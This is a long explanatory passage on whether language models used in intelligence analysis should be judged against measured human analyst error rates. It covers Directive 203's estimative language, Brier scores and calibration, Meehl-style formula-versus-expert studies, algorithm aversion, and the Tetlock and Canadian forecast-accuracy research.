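# Human analyst error rates as the baseline for judging language models in intelligence work

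## What intelligence analysts judge and how their accuracy is scored

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other actors into judgments that officials and commanders can use to decide what to do. The information comes from recruited agents, satellite photographs, intercepted messages and open sources such as newspapers. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst who writes under a pen name, describes this arrangement as delegation in the September 2026 article *AI and expertise*. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, and military planners cannot inspect an enemy's missiles in person, so both rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them.

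Analysts have begun using language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, to summarise reports and to help draft and check assessments. Both models and analysts make mistakes, so one way to judge a model is to compare it with a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of people on the same task. That baseline is hard to establish in intelligence work because someone has to decide what counts as an error in an analyst's judgment and then count the errors.

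### Judgments and forecasts

Some of an analyst's questions concern the present, such as whether a factory makes fertiliser or nerve agent. The answer already exists, though the adversary may be trying to hide it. Other questions concern the future, and the analyst answers them with forecasts. Sherman Kent, the CIA veteran whom many regard as the father of modern intelligence analysis, held that most substantive intelligence consists of human judgment, with relatively little hard fact, and that decision-makers care most about judgments on what will happen next.

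The psychologist David Mandel, writing in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, recalls Kent's point and gives two forecasts from analysts' daily work, edited to remove sensitive details. In one, the analysts thought it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war within six months. In the other, they thought it "almost certain", or 9 in 10, that distrust between a country and a group would prevent a stronger alliance between them.

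Analysts rarely present a judgment like this on its own. They also describe the sources, state their assumptions and discuss other explanations, and then colleagues and managers review and edit the text. The reviewed product is called finished intelligence. An "analyst error rate" can therefore refer to one person's first judgments or to products that several people have corrected, and the two rates may not be close.

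### Where language models enter the work

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described the report as the work of AI alone. Ellis also said that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), he expects them to draft key judgments, edit for clarity and check drafts against the agency's standards, while analysts do the thinking. According to the same article, CIA officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

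A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the US intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, as Collins (2026) reports in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) spent part of the summer building a platform that runs an analyst's query against language models, internal documents and older databases at once and combines the results, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOW CDAO*. One US Air Force intelligence staff sees summarization as the main benefit, because a model that retrieves documents before it answers can condense everything the agencies know on a topic. The same staff warns in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* that identical inputs can produce different outputs and that the model may invent its sources.

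The clerical help that language models give, such as summaries and translation, is hard to separate from analysis. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal, argues that models also generate hypotheses and so shape how an analyst frames a problem before the analyst reaches a conclusion. Many of those hypotheses are convincing but wrong, and an analyst short of time may accept them without checking. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*, CIA analysts are still trying out ways to evaluate, validate and cite what a model contributes.

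### What Directive 203 asks of a judgment

The CIA's AI coworkers are to compare drafts against the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which binds all US intelligence agencies. After two failures, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required in 2004 that someone evaluate the quality of intelligence products, according to the National Intelligence University. The directive followed in 2007. The Director of National Intelligence approved a revised version in 2015 and approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the official summary, *IC Analytic Standards*.

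*Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources and compliant with nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate reported information from their own assumptions, weigh alternative explanations and say when a judgment has changed since the last product. The eighth standard, accuracy, requires analysts to make the most accurate judgments the information allows and forbids them to avoid hard questions for fear of being wrong.

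For probabilities the directive prescribes estimative language, a fixed vocabulary in which each phrase stands for a range:

| Phrase | Alternative phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
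| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts judge the likelihood of an event separately from their confidence in the evidence and logic behind that judgment, so an analyst can think a coup unlikely and have little confidence in that view. They are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The 2007 version left confidence levels undefined, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies used them inconsistently as a result. The 2015 text lists what confidence may rest on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but does not define the difference between "high" and "moderate".

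The directive doesn't mention AI, but Major General Robert Kinney of the DIA reads it, together with a companion directive on sourcing, as requiring models to be able to explain how they reached their answers. He says this has held the agency back from adopting some systems.

ODNI checks compliance by reviewing hundreds of finished products, surveying analysts and interviewing senior readers. These reviews mostly grade how a product handles its sources, reasoning and wording, and a product can do all of that well and still be wrong. The grades can also vary with the rater. *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, an editorial on a set of research papers, describes an experiment by Marcoci and colleagues in which single raters applied the tradecraft standards unreliably, and dependable marks required groups of three or more. In *The ODNI Rating Scale*, van Gelder (2019) raised the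 question of whether the office's scale measures quality at all.

### False alarms, misses and the Brier score

Measuring accuracy means comparing judgments with what turned out to be true. A yes-or-no judgment can be wrong in two ways. Calling a fertiliser factory a weapons plant is a false positive, and the reverse mistake is a false negative. The Iraq estimate was a major false positive, while the failure to warn of the September 11 attacks was a false negative.

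A single error rate does not distinguish misses from false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 100 suspect sites are weapons plants. An analyst who answers "no" every time is right in 95 cases but misses every plant. A change in the mix of errors also does not, by itself, show a change in skill. If an agency punishes misses, its analysts can flag more sites, and they will miss fewer plants and raise more false alarms without having become any better at telling plants from other sites.

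Forecasts with probabilities need a finer measure, usually the Brier score. It is the average of $(f-c)^2$ over all the forecasts, where $f$ is the stated probability and the outcome $c$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts at 90%. Each one that comes true adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the total, and each one that fails adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$. If nine come true, the total is $9 \times 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.90$, and the Brier score, which is the average, is 0.09. If only six come true, the total is $6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81 = 3.30$, and the score is 0.33. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. The analyst who was right six times out of ten did worse than that because the stated certainty was far too high.

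That was a failure of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 90%, the event happens about nine times in ten. Forecasters are overconfident when they state more certainty than their accuracy warrants, and underconfident when they state less. They also need discrimination (also called "resolution"), the ability to separate events that will happen from events that will not. A forecaster who says 50% about everything is perfectly calibrated if half the events occur, but has no discrimination, so the forecasts are useless.

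The Brier score combines these two qualities with a third quantity, the difficulty of the questions. *How to measure metacognition*, a methods paper in psychology, gives the formula as

$$\text{Brier score} = O + C - R,$$

where $O$ is the variance of the outcomes, $C$ the penalty for poor calibration and $R$ the credit for discrimination. Imagine twenty events in two groups of ten. Nine events happen in group A and one in group B, so half happen overall and $O = 0.25$.

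| Forecaster | $C$ | $R$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| says 50% for every event | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| says 90% for group A, 10% for group B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| says 60% for group A, 40% for group B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The forecaster in the bottom row knows exactly as much as the one in the middle row but is underconfident. A manager who has seen the forecaster's record can correct this fairly easily by moving the estimates closer to 0 or 100 percent. This adjustment would not help a forecaster who cannot tell group A from group B.

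Because of the $O$ term, the same Brier score can reflect different levels of skill on different sets of events. A score of 0.09 is excellent on the twenty events above, but on a set where nine in ten events happen, anyone who knows that rate can get 0.09 by saying 90% each time. Brier scores for people and models are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions, preferably at the same time and with the same information.

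Across many judgments, bias is consistent error in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. If a country has 100 missiles and five analysts estimate 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140, their average is 120, so their bias is 20 and the variance of their estimates is 200. The mean squared error is 600, which equals the squared bias (400) plus the variance (200). Averaging the five estimates removes the noise but not the bias, and adding more analysts with the same bias would not reduce it.

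### Why few agencies have these numbers

All this arithmetic needs a probability and an outcome, and intelligence products often supply neither in usable form.

People can read the same probability phrase differently. In 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, their staff put its chance of success at about 30%. The paper that reached President Kennedy gave the plan "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean favourable odds, according to *Value of Precision* (2017). Directive 203's standard vocabulary reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. If an event judged "likely" happens, the analyst's penalty is 0.04 if the scorer reads the word as 80% and 0.20 if the scorer reads it as 55%. If the event doesn't happen, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.30. Vocabularies also differ between countries. The Canadian analysts whom Mandel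 quotes meant 9 in 10 by "almost certain", a phrase that starts at 95% in the American table.

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) describes a way to score vaguely worded forecasts. Several reviewers read a product and write down the probability that its language conveys to them. If they roughly agree, their average is used as the forecast's probability. If their estimates vary widely, the sentence meant little. For example, a US estimate said that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Five reviewers put the probability that they would not be at 80%, 85%, 75%, 85% and 70%. Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged whether each event had occurred. One expert rated this forecast definitely false, and another could not answer.

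That split shows the trouble with scoring forecasts by their outcomes. Some outcomes remain secret or disputed for decades, and some forecasts are worded too loosely for anyone to judge whether they came true. Analysts also point to what is sometimes called the paradox of warning, in which a government prevents an attack because it was warned, and the forecast then looks wrong. Lehner and colleagues reply that researchers can measure this effect by having independent judges mark which forecasts influenced events, then comparing the accuracy of the marked and unmarked groups. They add that when early warnings are phrased as small chances, most of them should come to nothing if they are well calibrated.

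Some analysts object to scoring forecasts and would rather review the reasoning, because sound analysis can produce a wrong forecast and poor analysis can produce a correct one by luck. Lehner and colleagues accept this for a single case, but they distrust review for judging a method or an agency over many cases, because people misremember what they predicted. In research by Philip Tetlock, political analysts remembered their own probabilities as 10 to 15 points closer to what actually happened than they had been. An analyst who said 60% may recall 70% if the event occurred and 50% if it did not.

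Secrecy limits who can score intelligence estimates. Of the ten products that Lehner and colleagues scored, eight came from the commercial firms Jane's and Stratfor, and the other two were the declassified key judgments of American estimates. So the agencies are left to keep their own records, and few do. A scholar quoted in *Assessing estimative accuracy* (2014) answers the question of how bad estimates are with "no one knows". In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, a study of Canadian assessments, Mandel and Barnes (2014) noted that nobody had made a concerted effort to study accuracy over a large set of assessments. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, still found that most intelligence organisations did not track their forecasts and so did not know how accurate or biased they were.

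Language models have started a dispute over that gap in the records. One side argues that a model's mistakes should be compared with the measured accuracy, consistency and bias of analysts. Van Gelder's *How to track and share forecasting performance* (2019) similarly says that forecasters should be judged against achievable benchmarks and not only against perfection. The other side replies that an error rate alone is misleading because a model's errors are systematic, hard to notice and shared across users. The retired CIA officer Sean Barnes argues in the book review *Language Machines* (2026) that generative AI has made bias harder to spot and easier to spread.

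## The argument for comparing models with people

The argument for judging language models against a human baseline has four steps:

1. The choice is between available ways of doing the work, and none of them is perfect.
2. The people who do the work now are often wrong, and researchers have measured how often.
3. Human errors and model errors are alike in what matters: how much they cost, whether they happen independently and how easily someone can detect them.
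4. The method with the lower error rate is therefore the more reliable one.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that models and people make similar errors. A lower error rate does little to show which method is better if one method's mistakes do more harm, spread further or are harder to catch.

In June 2026, the CIA's director said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology because "it doesn't exist", and that it would take "smart risks" and correct course along the way (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He was talking about giving CIA officers AI and other new tools, and he did not compare models with analysts. He added that good intelligence would always require good judgment and that only people could decide which path to follow. His remarks make the argument's opening point, that AI need not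 be perfect to be used, which is a much weaker claim than that a model is more reliable than an analyst.

### Formulas and experts

The argument is older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' judgments about what would happen to a patient, student or prisoner with predictions from a formula or table that combined the facts. He called the first method clinical and the second statistical. The statistical method did as well as the experts or better in nearly every study.

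Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace these comparisons back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable for each prisoner. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They left a sizable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for everyone.

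By 1996 Grove had gathered 136 such studies, mostly about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two methods were about equal in 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. A method counted as clearly better only if the gap was at least roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The experts usually had more information than the formula and never had less. Professional training and experience made little difference to the result. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of that work.

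These results show that a very simple formula can predict more accurately than trained professionals. They are weaker evidence about language models, because Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible, and a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. It also reads prose and produces a judgment without stated weights, so it resembles the clinician more than the formula.

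The subject matter differs too. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock call geopolitics an "algorithm-unfriendly domain" because its data are hard to quantify and its reference classes (sets of comparable past cases) are elusive. A parole board can learn from thousands of earlier prisoners, while an analyst who wants to know whether a particular government will fall has only a handful of loosely similar cases. Language models can use unquantified text, so the difficulty of quantifying data may limit them less than it limits a formula, but the shortage of comparable cases remains.

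Some clinicians thought it unethical to use a formula that nobody had tested on their own patients. Grove and Meehl found this objection strange coming from people who made grave decisions every day without recording how often they were right. The same reply applies to an agency that asks for a model's error rate but has never measured its analysts'.

### Why people abandon a better forecaster

Most professionals kept trusting their own judgment. One possible explanation is that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested this in five studies with about 2,400 participants.

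In the first, participants acted as business school admissions officers, reading the application data of real students and predicting how each had ranked among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical formula from the same kinds of data. One group saw the formula's predictions for 15 students and the students' actual ranks, another made its own predictions and saw the actual ranks, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the formula's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the actual rank.

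The formula was the better choice in every study. In the first study, it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the formula's on the admissions task and 90–97% larger when they ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the formula's predictions chose it less often than those who had not. This included participants who had seen both human predictions and the formula's, 83% of whom had just seen the formula do better.

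In all four studies that tested this, people became less confident in the formula after seeing its errors. Only one of the studies found a drop in confidence when people saw another person's larger errors.

These experiments help explain how people come to judge machines against perfection while excusing human mistakes. But Dietvorst and colleagues could call the participants' choice a mistake only because they had scored both forecasters on the same cases. An agency that drops a language model after one bad answer may be making the same mistake or may be right, and it can't tell which unless it scores the model and its analysts on the same cases. The participants also learned the true answer after each practice forecast, while analysts often never learn it.

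People have other reasons to avoid algorithms, and some may be good. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* lists a desire for control and a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm does not. That belief can be correct in intelligence work, where an analyst may have read a secret report that the model has not. The desire for control seems easier to satisfy, since Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

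*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included estimating numbers from a picture and forecasting which songs would be popular. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who forecast regularly, and they were less accurate because they gave the advice too little weight.

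Reviews of this research find that people's average attitude to AI is close to neutral. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in which Jackson Lu and colleagues reviewed 163 studies and concluded that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task does not call for personal treatment. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 76,142 participants and finds a slight average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation, though this depends strongly on context.

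Few of these studies come close to an analyst's work. In one that does, *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. When offered advice that combined the two, they preferred that.

Distrust of machines is not universal, so agencies cannot correct for it by trusting models more in every case. If the pattern Logg and colleagues found holds in government, experienced analysts may use a model's advice too little, while officials who consult the model directly may follow it too readily.

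### No available method is perfect

The premise that every method is imperfect is hard to dispute. Martin says the purpose of intelligence is to reduce uncertainty, and nobody expects an intelligence service to remove it. An agency that rejects a model for making mistakes still needs the work done, usually by people who also make mistakes.

Choosing between a person and a model leaves out other options, such as using both. Grove and Meehl rejected this objection because some predictions call for opposite actions. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and refuse the applicant. Their answer works for decisions, but much of an analyst's output is probabilities, which can be combined. If an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 30% and a model puts it at 60%, the agency can report 45%,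 or it can treat the disagreement as a reason to look at the evidence again.

Another option is to give no judgment, though the older research mostly set this aside. Grove left out comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict and the formula could not, because the clinicians might have looked better only by skipping the hard cases. That was sensible for a fair comparison, but an analyst who says "we don't know" may serve a reader better than a model that always answers. However, a commander who hears nothing about an enemy's plans must still decide whether to move troops, and Directive 203 does not let analysts avoid hard questions.

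Comparing models with the available methods also sets a near-perfect standard for some tasks. A careful analyst copies a casualty figure or a quotation from a report correctly almost every time, and ordinary software copies text exactly. A model that invents one quotation in fifty would be a bad choice for copying, even if it beat analysts at forecasting.

A single human error rate for "analysis" would therefore hide differences between tasks. In *We Have Been Here Before*, Malphurs (2026), a senior CIA analyst, recommends examining the work itself to see which tasks benefit from AI and which become more error-prone. He found a model useful for summarising and comparing texts and weakest at deciding what mattered and what to leave out. These findings come from his experience of writing one article with the model, so they are only a reasonable starting point for testing.

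### How much the record of human error proves

The best defence of the claim about analysts' errors is that anyone who claims to be an exception needs evidence. Grove and Meehl imagined a clinician who accepts that formulas usually predict more accurately than clinicians but says the finding doesn't apply to him. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, he can't assume he is one of them without a record of his own predictions. Likewise, an agency that has never scored its forecasts has no grounds for assuming that its analysts are unusually accurate.

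A missing record doesn't show that the analysts are bad, though. The evidence from intelligence work is limited and uneven. Lehner and colleagues scored mostly commercial products, and the larger body of work by Mandel and his colleagues comes from Canada. Much of the other evidence concerns doctors, students and volunteers in forecasting tournaments. The same people can also be good at one part of a task and poor at another, as the psychiatrists in Burgess's study were.

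A list of famous failures is even weaker evidence. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo, cites Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Iranian Revolution of 1979 and the September 11 attacks, and argues that language models offer the best current way to improve forecasting. We can't calculate an error rate from four missed events without also counting correct warnings and false alarms. The four cases also don't show that a model with the same reports would have predicted the events. Some questions are close to unpredictable, and a high human error rate on those is due more to the difficulty of the questions than to the analysts.

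### Whether the errors are alike

A model can make fewer errors than analysts in its drafts and still lose that advantage after review if its errors are harder to detect. In a hypothetical example, analysts' drafts are wrong on 20 judgments out of 100 and a model's on 12. Reviewers catch 12 of the analysts' errors, because the reasoning looks odd or a colleague knows the country, but only 3 of the model's, because its prose is fluent and every claim appears to have a source. The analysts' finished work then contains 8 errors and the model's contains 9.

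Whether errors are independent also matters. If 40 analysts each independently misread a report 5% of the time, on average two will be wrong, and the other 38 can correct them. If all 40 rely on one model that also misreads reports 5% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, they will all be wrong one time in twenty, with no disagreement to alert them to the mistake.

Errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Misspelling a minister's name and mistaking a nerve agent plant for a fertiliser factory each count as one error, so a method that makes fewer errors overall may still make more of the disastrous ones.

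People who think the errors are alike point out that analysts' mistakes are not independent either, since analysts in one agency read the same reports, share assumptions and sometimes defer to the same senior colleague. Human mistakes can also be hard to detect. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that a finished document usually doesn't come with a record of the hypotheses the analyst considered or the source biases the analyst weighed. It argues that analysts using well-designed AI tools could record these steps in a log that others could search and audit. Such a log might make work done with a model easier to check than work done without one, but only if the log shows what produced the judgment and reviewers have time to read it.

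On the opposing side, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper from Princeton, argues that intelligence is "not just a high-stakes version of typical LLM use" and that the core tendencies of language models diverge from what intelligence work needs. Malphurs describes one such tendency in the model he worked with, which made its text sound more complete than it was and wrote with authority where it should have admitted uncertainty. He warns that readers can easily mistake orderly paragraphs and a confident tone for judgment. Human analysts can write this way too, so his observation counts against the argument only if models do it more often or reviewers are worse at noticing it in model-written text. Researchers can measure both, as well as how often different models make the same mistake.

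### From error rate to reliability

If the errors were alike, average error rates would still matter to an official relying on a single assessment. Grove and Meehl used a thought experiment to answer the medical version of the objection that averages don't apply to individual cases. A dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one loaded with one round and the other with five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once. In the same way, an official who must rely on one assessment does better to take it from the method that is usually right.

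The choice between the revolvers is easy because the odds are known and apply exactly to the case. Grove and Meehl concede that choosing a reference class is a real problem, since the same patient belongs to many groups with different rates. The problem is worse in intelligence work. A model might have a low error rate on questions about elections, which have polls and plenty of news coverage, and a much higher one on questions about a secret weapons programme. A lower overall error rate would then be a poor guide to which method to trust on the weapons programme. Agencies also replace their models, and one version's score is only indirect evidence about the next.

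### Four things to compare a model with

The phrase "better than a human" doesn't specify which human work the model must beat, and there are at least four possibilities. The figures below continue the invented example, in which a model's unreviewed drafts contain 12 errors in 100 judgments, and add a made-up figure for an analyst who drafts with a model's help.

| Comparator | Errors in 100 judgments | Model's unreviewed draft (12 errors) |
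|---|---|---|
| perfection | 0 | worse |
| one analyst's first judgment | 20 | better |
| finished intelligence | 8 | worse |
| an analyst working with a model | 10 | worse |

Perfection is useful as the zero point for counting errors, but requiring it would rule out human analysts as well as language models. It makes sense as a target mainly for copying and similar tasks, which people or software can do almost perfectly.

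One analyst's first judgment is the fair comparison for a model's first draft. This comparison also favors the model most, because it leaves out the colleagues and managers who correct the analyst's work. An advocate can't use it to show that a model could replace the whole process, because the finished product also depends on those corrections.

Finished intelligence is the right standard when a model's text would go straight to a decision-maker. Even then, a fair test would give the model's drafts the same review as the analysts' drafts. In the example, the model still has 9 errors after that review, against the analysts' 8. This comparison applies most directly to the CIA's report written by AI alone. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, an account of a conference, reports that the retired CIA executive Wayne McCool wants analysts to experiment broadly with AI but wants the agencies to keep unrefined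 output away from policymakers.

The CIA's plan for AI "coworkers" is closest to an analyst working with a model. Neither the analyst's error rate nor the model's predicts the error rate of the two together. The analyst may catch the model's mistakes and use its good suggestions, but may also accept its wrong answers and overrule its right ones. To measure the combined error rate, an agency would have to give the same questions to analysts with and without the model, review both sets of answers in the same way, and count the errors that remain.

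## How accurate human analysts and forecasters are

The error counts in the table above are invented. Researchers have scored real people's judgments about world affairs in only a handful of studies, and the results vary widely. Analysts in one Canadian unit put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%. In a survey of nearly 1,900 national security officials, about two thirds would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question.

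### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of expert forecasts in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists to forecast events, most of which would be settled one, three or five years later, according to *Long range subjective probability*, a later analysis of part of his data. The questions included whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. The specialists often had trouble beating simple statistical models, and even chance, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015).

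Mandel and Barnes compared their own results with Tetlock's and reported that his most accurate experts were the "foxes", who drew on many ideas rather than one big theory. Even the foxes' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variance in outcomes, so in the Brier formula their credit for discrimination ($R$) was about a fifth of the outcome variance ($O$). The stronger statistical models did much better than the foxes. The experts were overconfident as a group, and experience didn't make them more accurate.

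In this study, Tetlock found that specialists forecast no better on their own subject than "dilettantes" did. The research consultancy Arb checked the book for its review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and found that the dilettantes were also experts with doctorates, answering questions outside their own field. Undergraduates did far worse. The study therefore shows that knowing one region in depth added little to a general training in politics. It doesn't show that experts know no more than amateurs, though people sometimes retell it that way.

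### Forecasts by Canadian analysts

Mandel and Barnes found much better results among working analysts. They studied 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011 while covering the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic analysis unit. Mandel recalls in Policy Options that Barnes was already tracking how the unit's forecasts turned out when they met.

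The analysts wrote a probability beside each forecast in the internal draft, using a nine-step scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, and a manager reviewed it. By then the analyst had usually consulted colleagues and other officials. Mandel and Barnes therefore treat the forecasts as the organisation's work more than any one person's, and as close to finished intelligence. Two experts from outside the division later decided whether each event had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90%.

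The mean Brier score was 0.074. It breaks down as

$$0.240 + 0.016 - 0.182 = 0.074,$$

where 0.240 is the variance of the outcomes, 0.016 the penalty for poor calibration and 0.182 the credit for discrimination. Someone who knew only how often the events happened overall, and gave that figure every time, would have scored 0.240. The analysts explained 76% of the variance, against the 20% of Tetlock's foxes. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events from non-events, so experience did matter here.

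The analysts' probabilities were mostly too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they had said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. On average, their probabilities were about 13 percentage points from the true frequencies. Mandel and Barnes tried a simple correction that moved 75% up to 90%, 90% up to 100%, and the low values down in the same way. This reduced the average gap to under 5 points. However, they had fitted the correction to these same forecasts, and they advised other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own record.

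Some of the unit's forecasts are missing from these figures. About 16% had no number, because the analyst had used a word such as "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20% had outcomes that the judges couldn't settle, usually because the forecast was too loosely worded. Mandel and Barnes tested whether these gaps had flattered the analysts:

- They scored the unsettled outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on which way the evidence leaned. The mean Brier score rose to 0.090.
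- They treated every forecast without a number as a 50% forecast. The score rose to 0.097.

Both scores are still very good, but the first test is lenient. If an analyst says 90% and the judges record the outcome as 0.5, the penalty is 0.16, compared with 0.81 if the event had clearly failed to happen. The test can't show how the analysts would have done if all their forecasts had been clear enough to be judged plainly right or wrong.

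The officials who received the finished reports saw only the probability words, not the numbers. Mandel and Irwin reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and found that accuracy falls substantially if readers interpret those words for themselves. The 0.074 therefore measures the accuracy of what the analysts meant, and what their readers understood was probably less accurate.

Lehner and colleagues scored forecasts from ten published intelligence products, most of them commercial, with similar results. According to MITRE, the research organisation that published the work, the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, and events happened more often when the forecasts used stronger language.

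### How hard the Canadian questions were

*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) praised the Canadian study but doubted that its scores could be compared with those in Tetlock's book. Tetlock's experts had done worst on long-range questions, often five years ahead or more, while 59% of the Canadian forecasts were for less than six months ahead and 96% for less than a year. His experts had also answered anonymously, so a bad forecast had no consequences for them, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend theirs to managers and readers.

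Their main objection was that the questions may have been easy. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means they gave a probability of 0% or 10% to events that did not happen, or 90% or 100% to events that did. The rest, which include all the misses, must therefore have averaged about 0.14 or more.

The variance of the outcomes was 0.240, close to its maximum of 0.25, which means that events and non-events were fairly evenly balanced. This doesn't show whether the questions were easy. The analysts could write either "the president will be re-elected" or "the president will not be re-elected", so a set of obvious questions could produce the same balance.

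Mandel and Barnes had experts rate each forecast as easier or harder, and the experts put 55% in the harder group. Tetlock and Mellers asked what the "harder" forecasts were being compared with. The experts also gave their ratings after the events, when hindsight can make a surprising outcome look predictable. For example, if the question is whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a deadly clash by a certain date, and they don't, a rater may call it easy even if the two sides came close to a battle that one nervous junior officer could have started.

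The analysts' underconfidence fits either view. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. So easy questions would tend to produce underconfident forecasts. Mandel and Barnes answer that the analysts were more underconfident on the harder questions, the opposite of the usual pattern. They attribute this to professional caution, since the analysts were also more underconfident on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Their answer depends on the difficulty ratings, which Tetlock and Mellers dispute.

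In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. The analysts were again well calibrated, good at discrimination and underconfident. To test whether easy topics explained these results, Mandel and Barnes looked separately at key judgments, the most authoritative statements in a report, and found them just as accurate as the rest. They also looked at forecasts of 5% or less and 95% or more, reasoning that analysts are most certain about easy questions. These forecasts separated events from non-events less well than the more cautious ones did.

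That is evidence against the idea that the good scores came from making many easy forecasts. The evidence is indirect, because neither importance nor an analyst's certainty is the same as difficulty. The other 1,609 forecasts, 44% of the total, were too vague to score. Mandel and Barnes calculated that the unit would still have done much better than guesswork even if all of these had been 50% forecasts.

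Tetlock and Mellers did not conclude that the Canadian analysts were bad, because the best teams in a forecasting tournament the two had taken part in achieved similar Brier scores over similar time frames. They concluded that Tetlock had not shown analysts to be hopelessly miscalibrated, and that nobody had shown them to be typically well calibrated.

### American reports against a prediction market

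American reports did much worse in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), a study funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The study used 41 reports from 2012 to 2014 on more than 30 regions. These were finished intelligence, and each gave the consensus of several agencies' leading experts on its topic. Stastny and Lehner turned statements in the reports into 99 forecasting questions.

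Stastny and Lehner compared the reports with a prediction market on a classified network, where participants bought and sold shares in outcomes and the price served as the group's probability. The market was open only to people in the intelligence agencies, several hundred of whom took part regularly, and it used points instead of money. Using the method from Lehner's earlier study, they had five experienced analysts who had not written the reports convert the reports' wording into probabilities.

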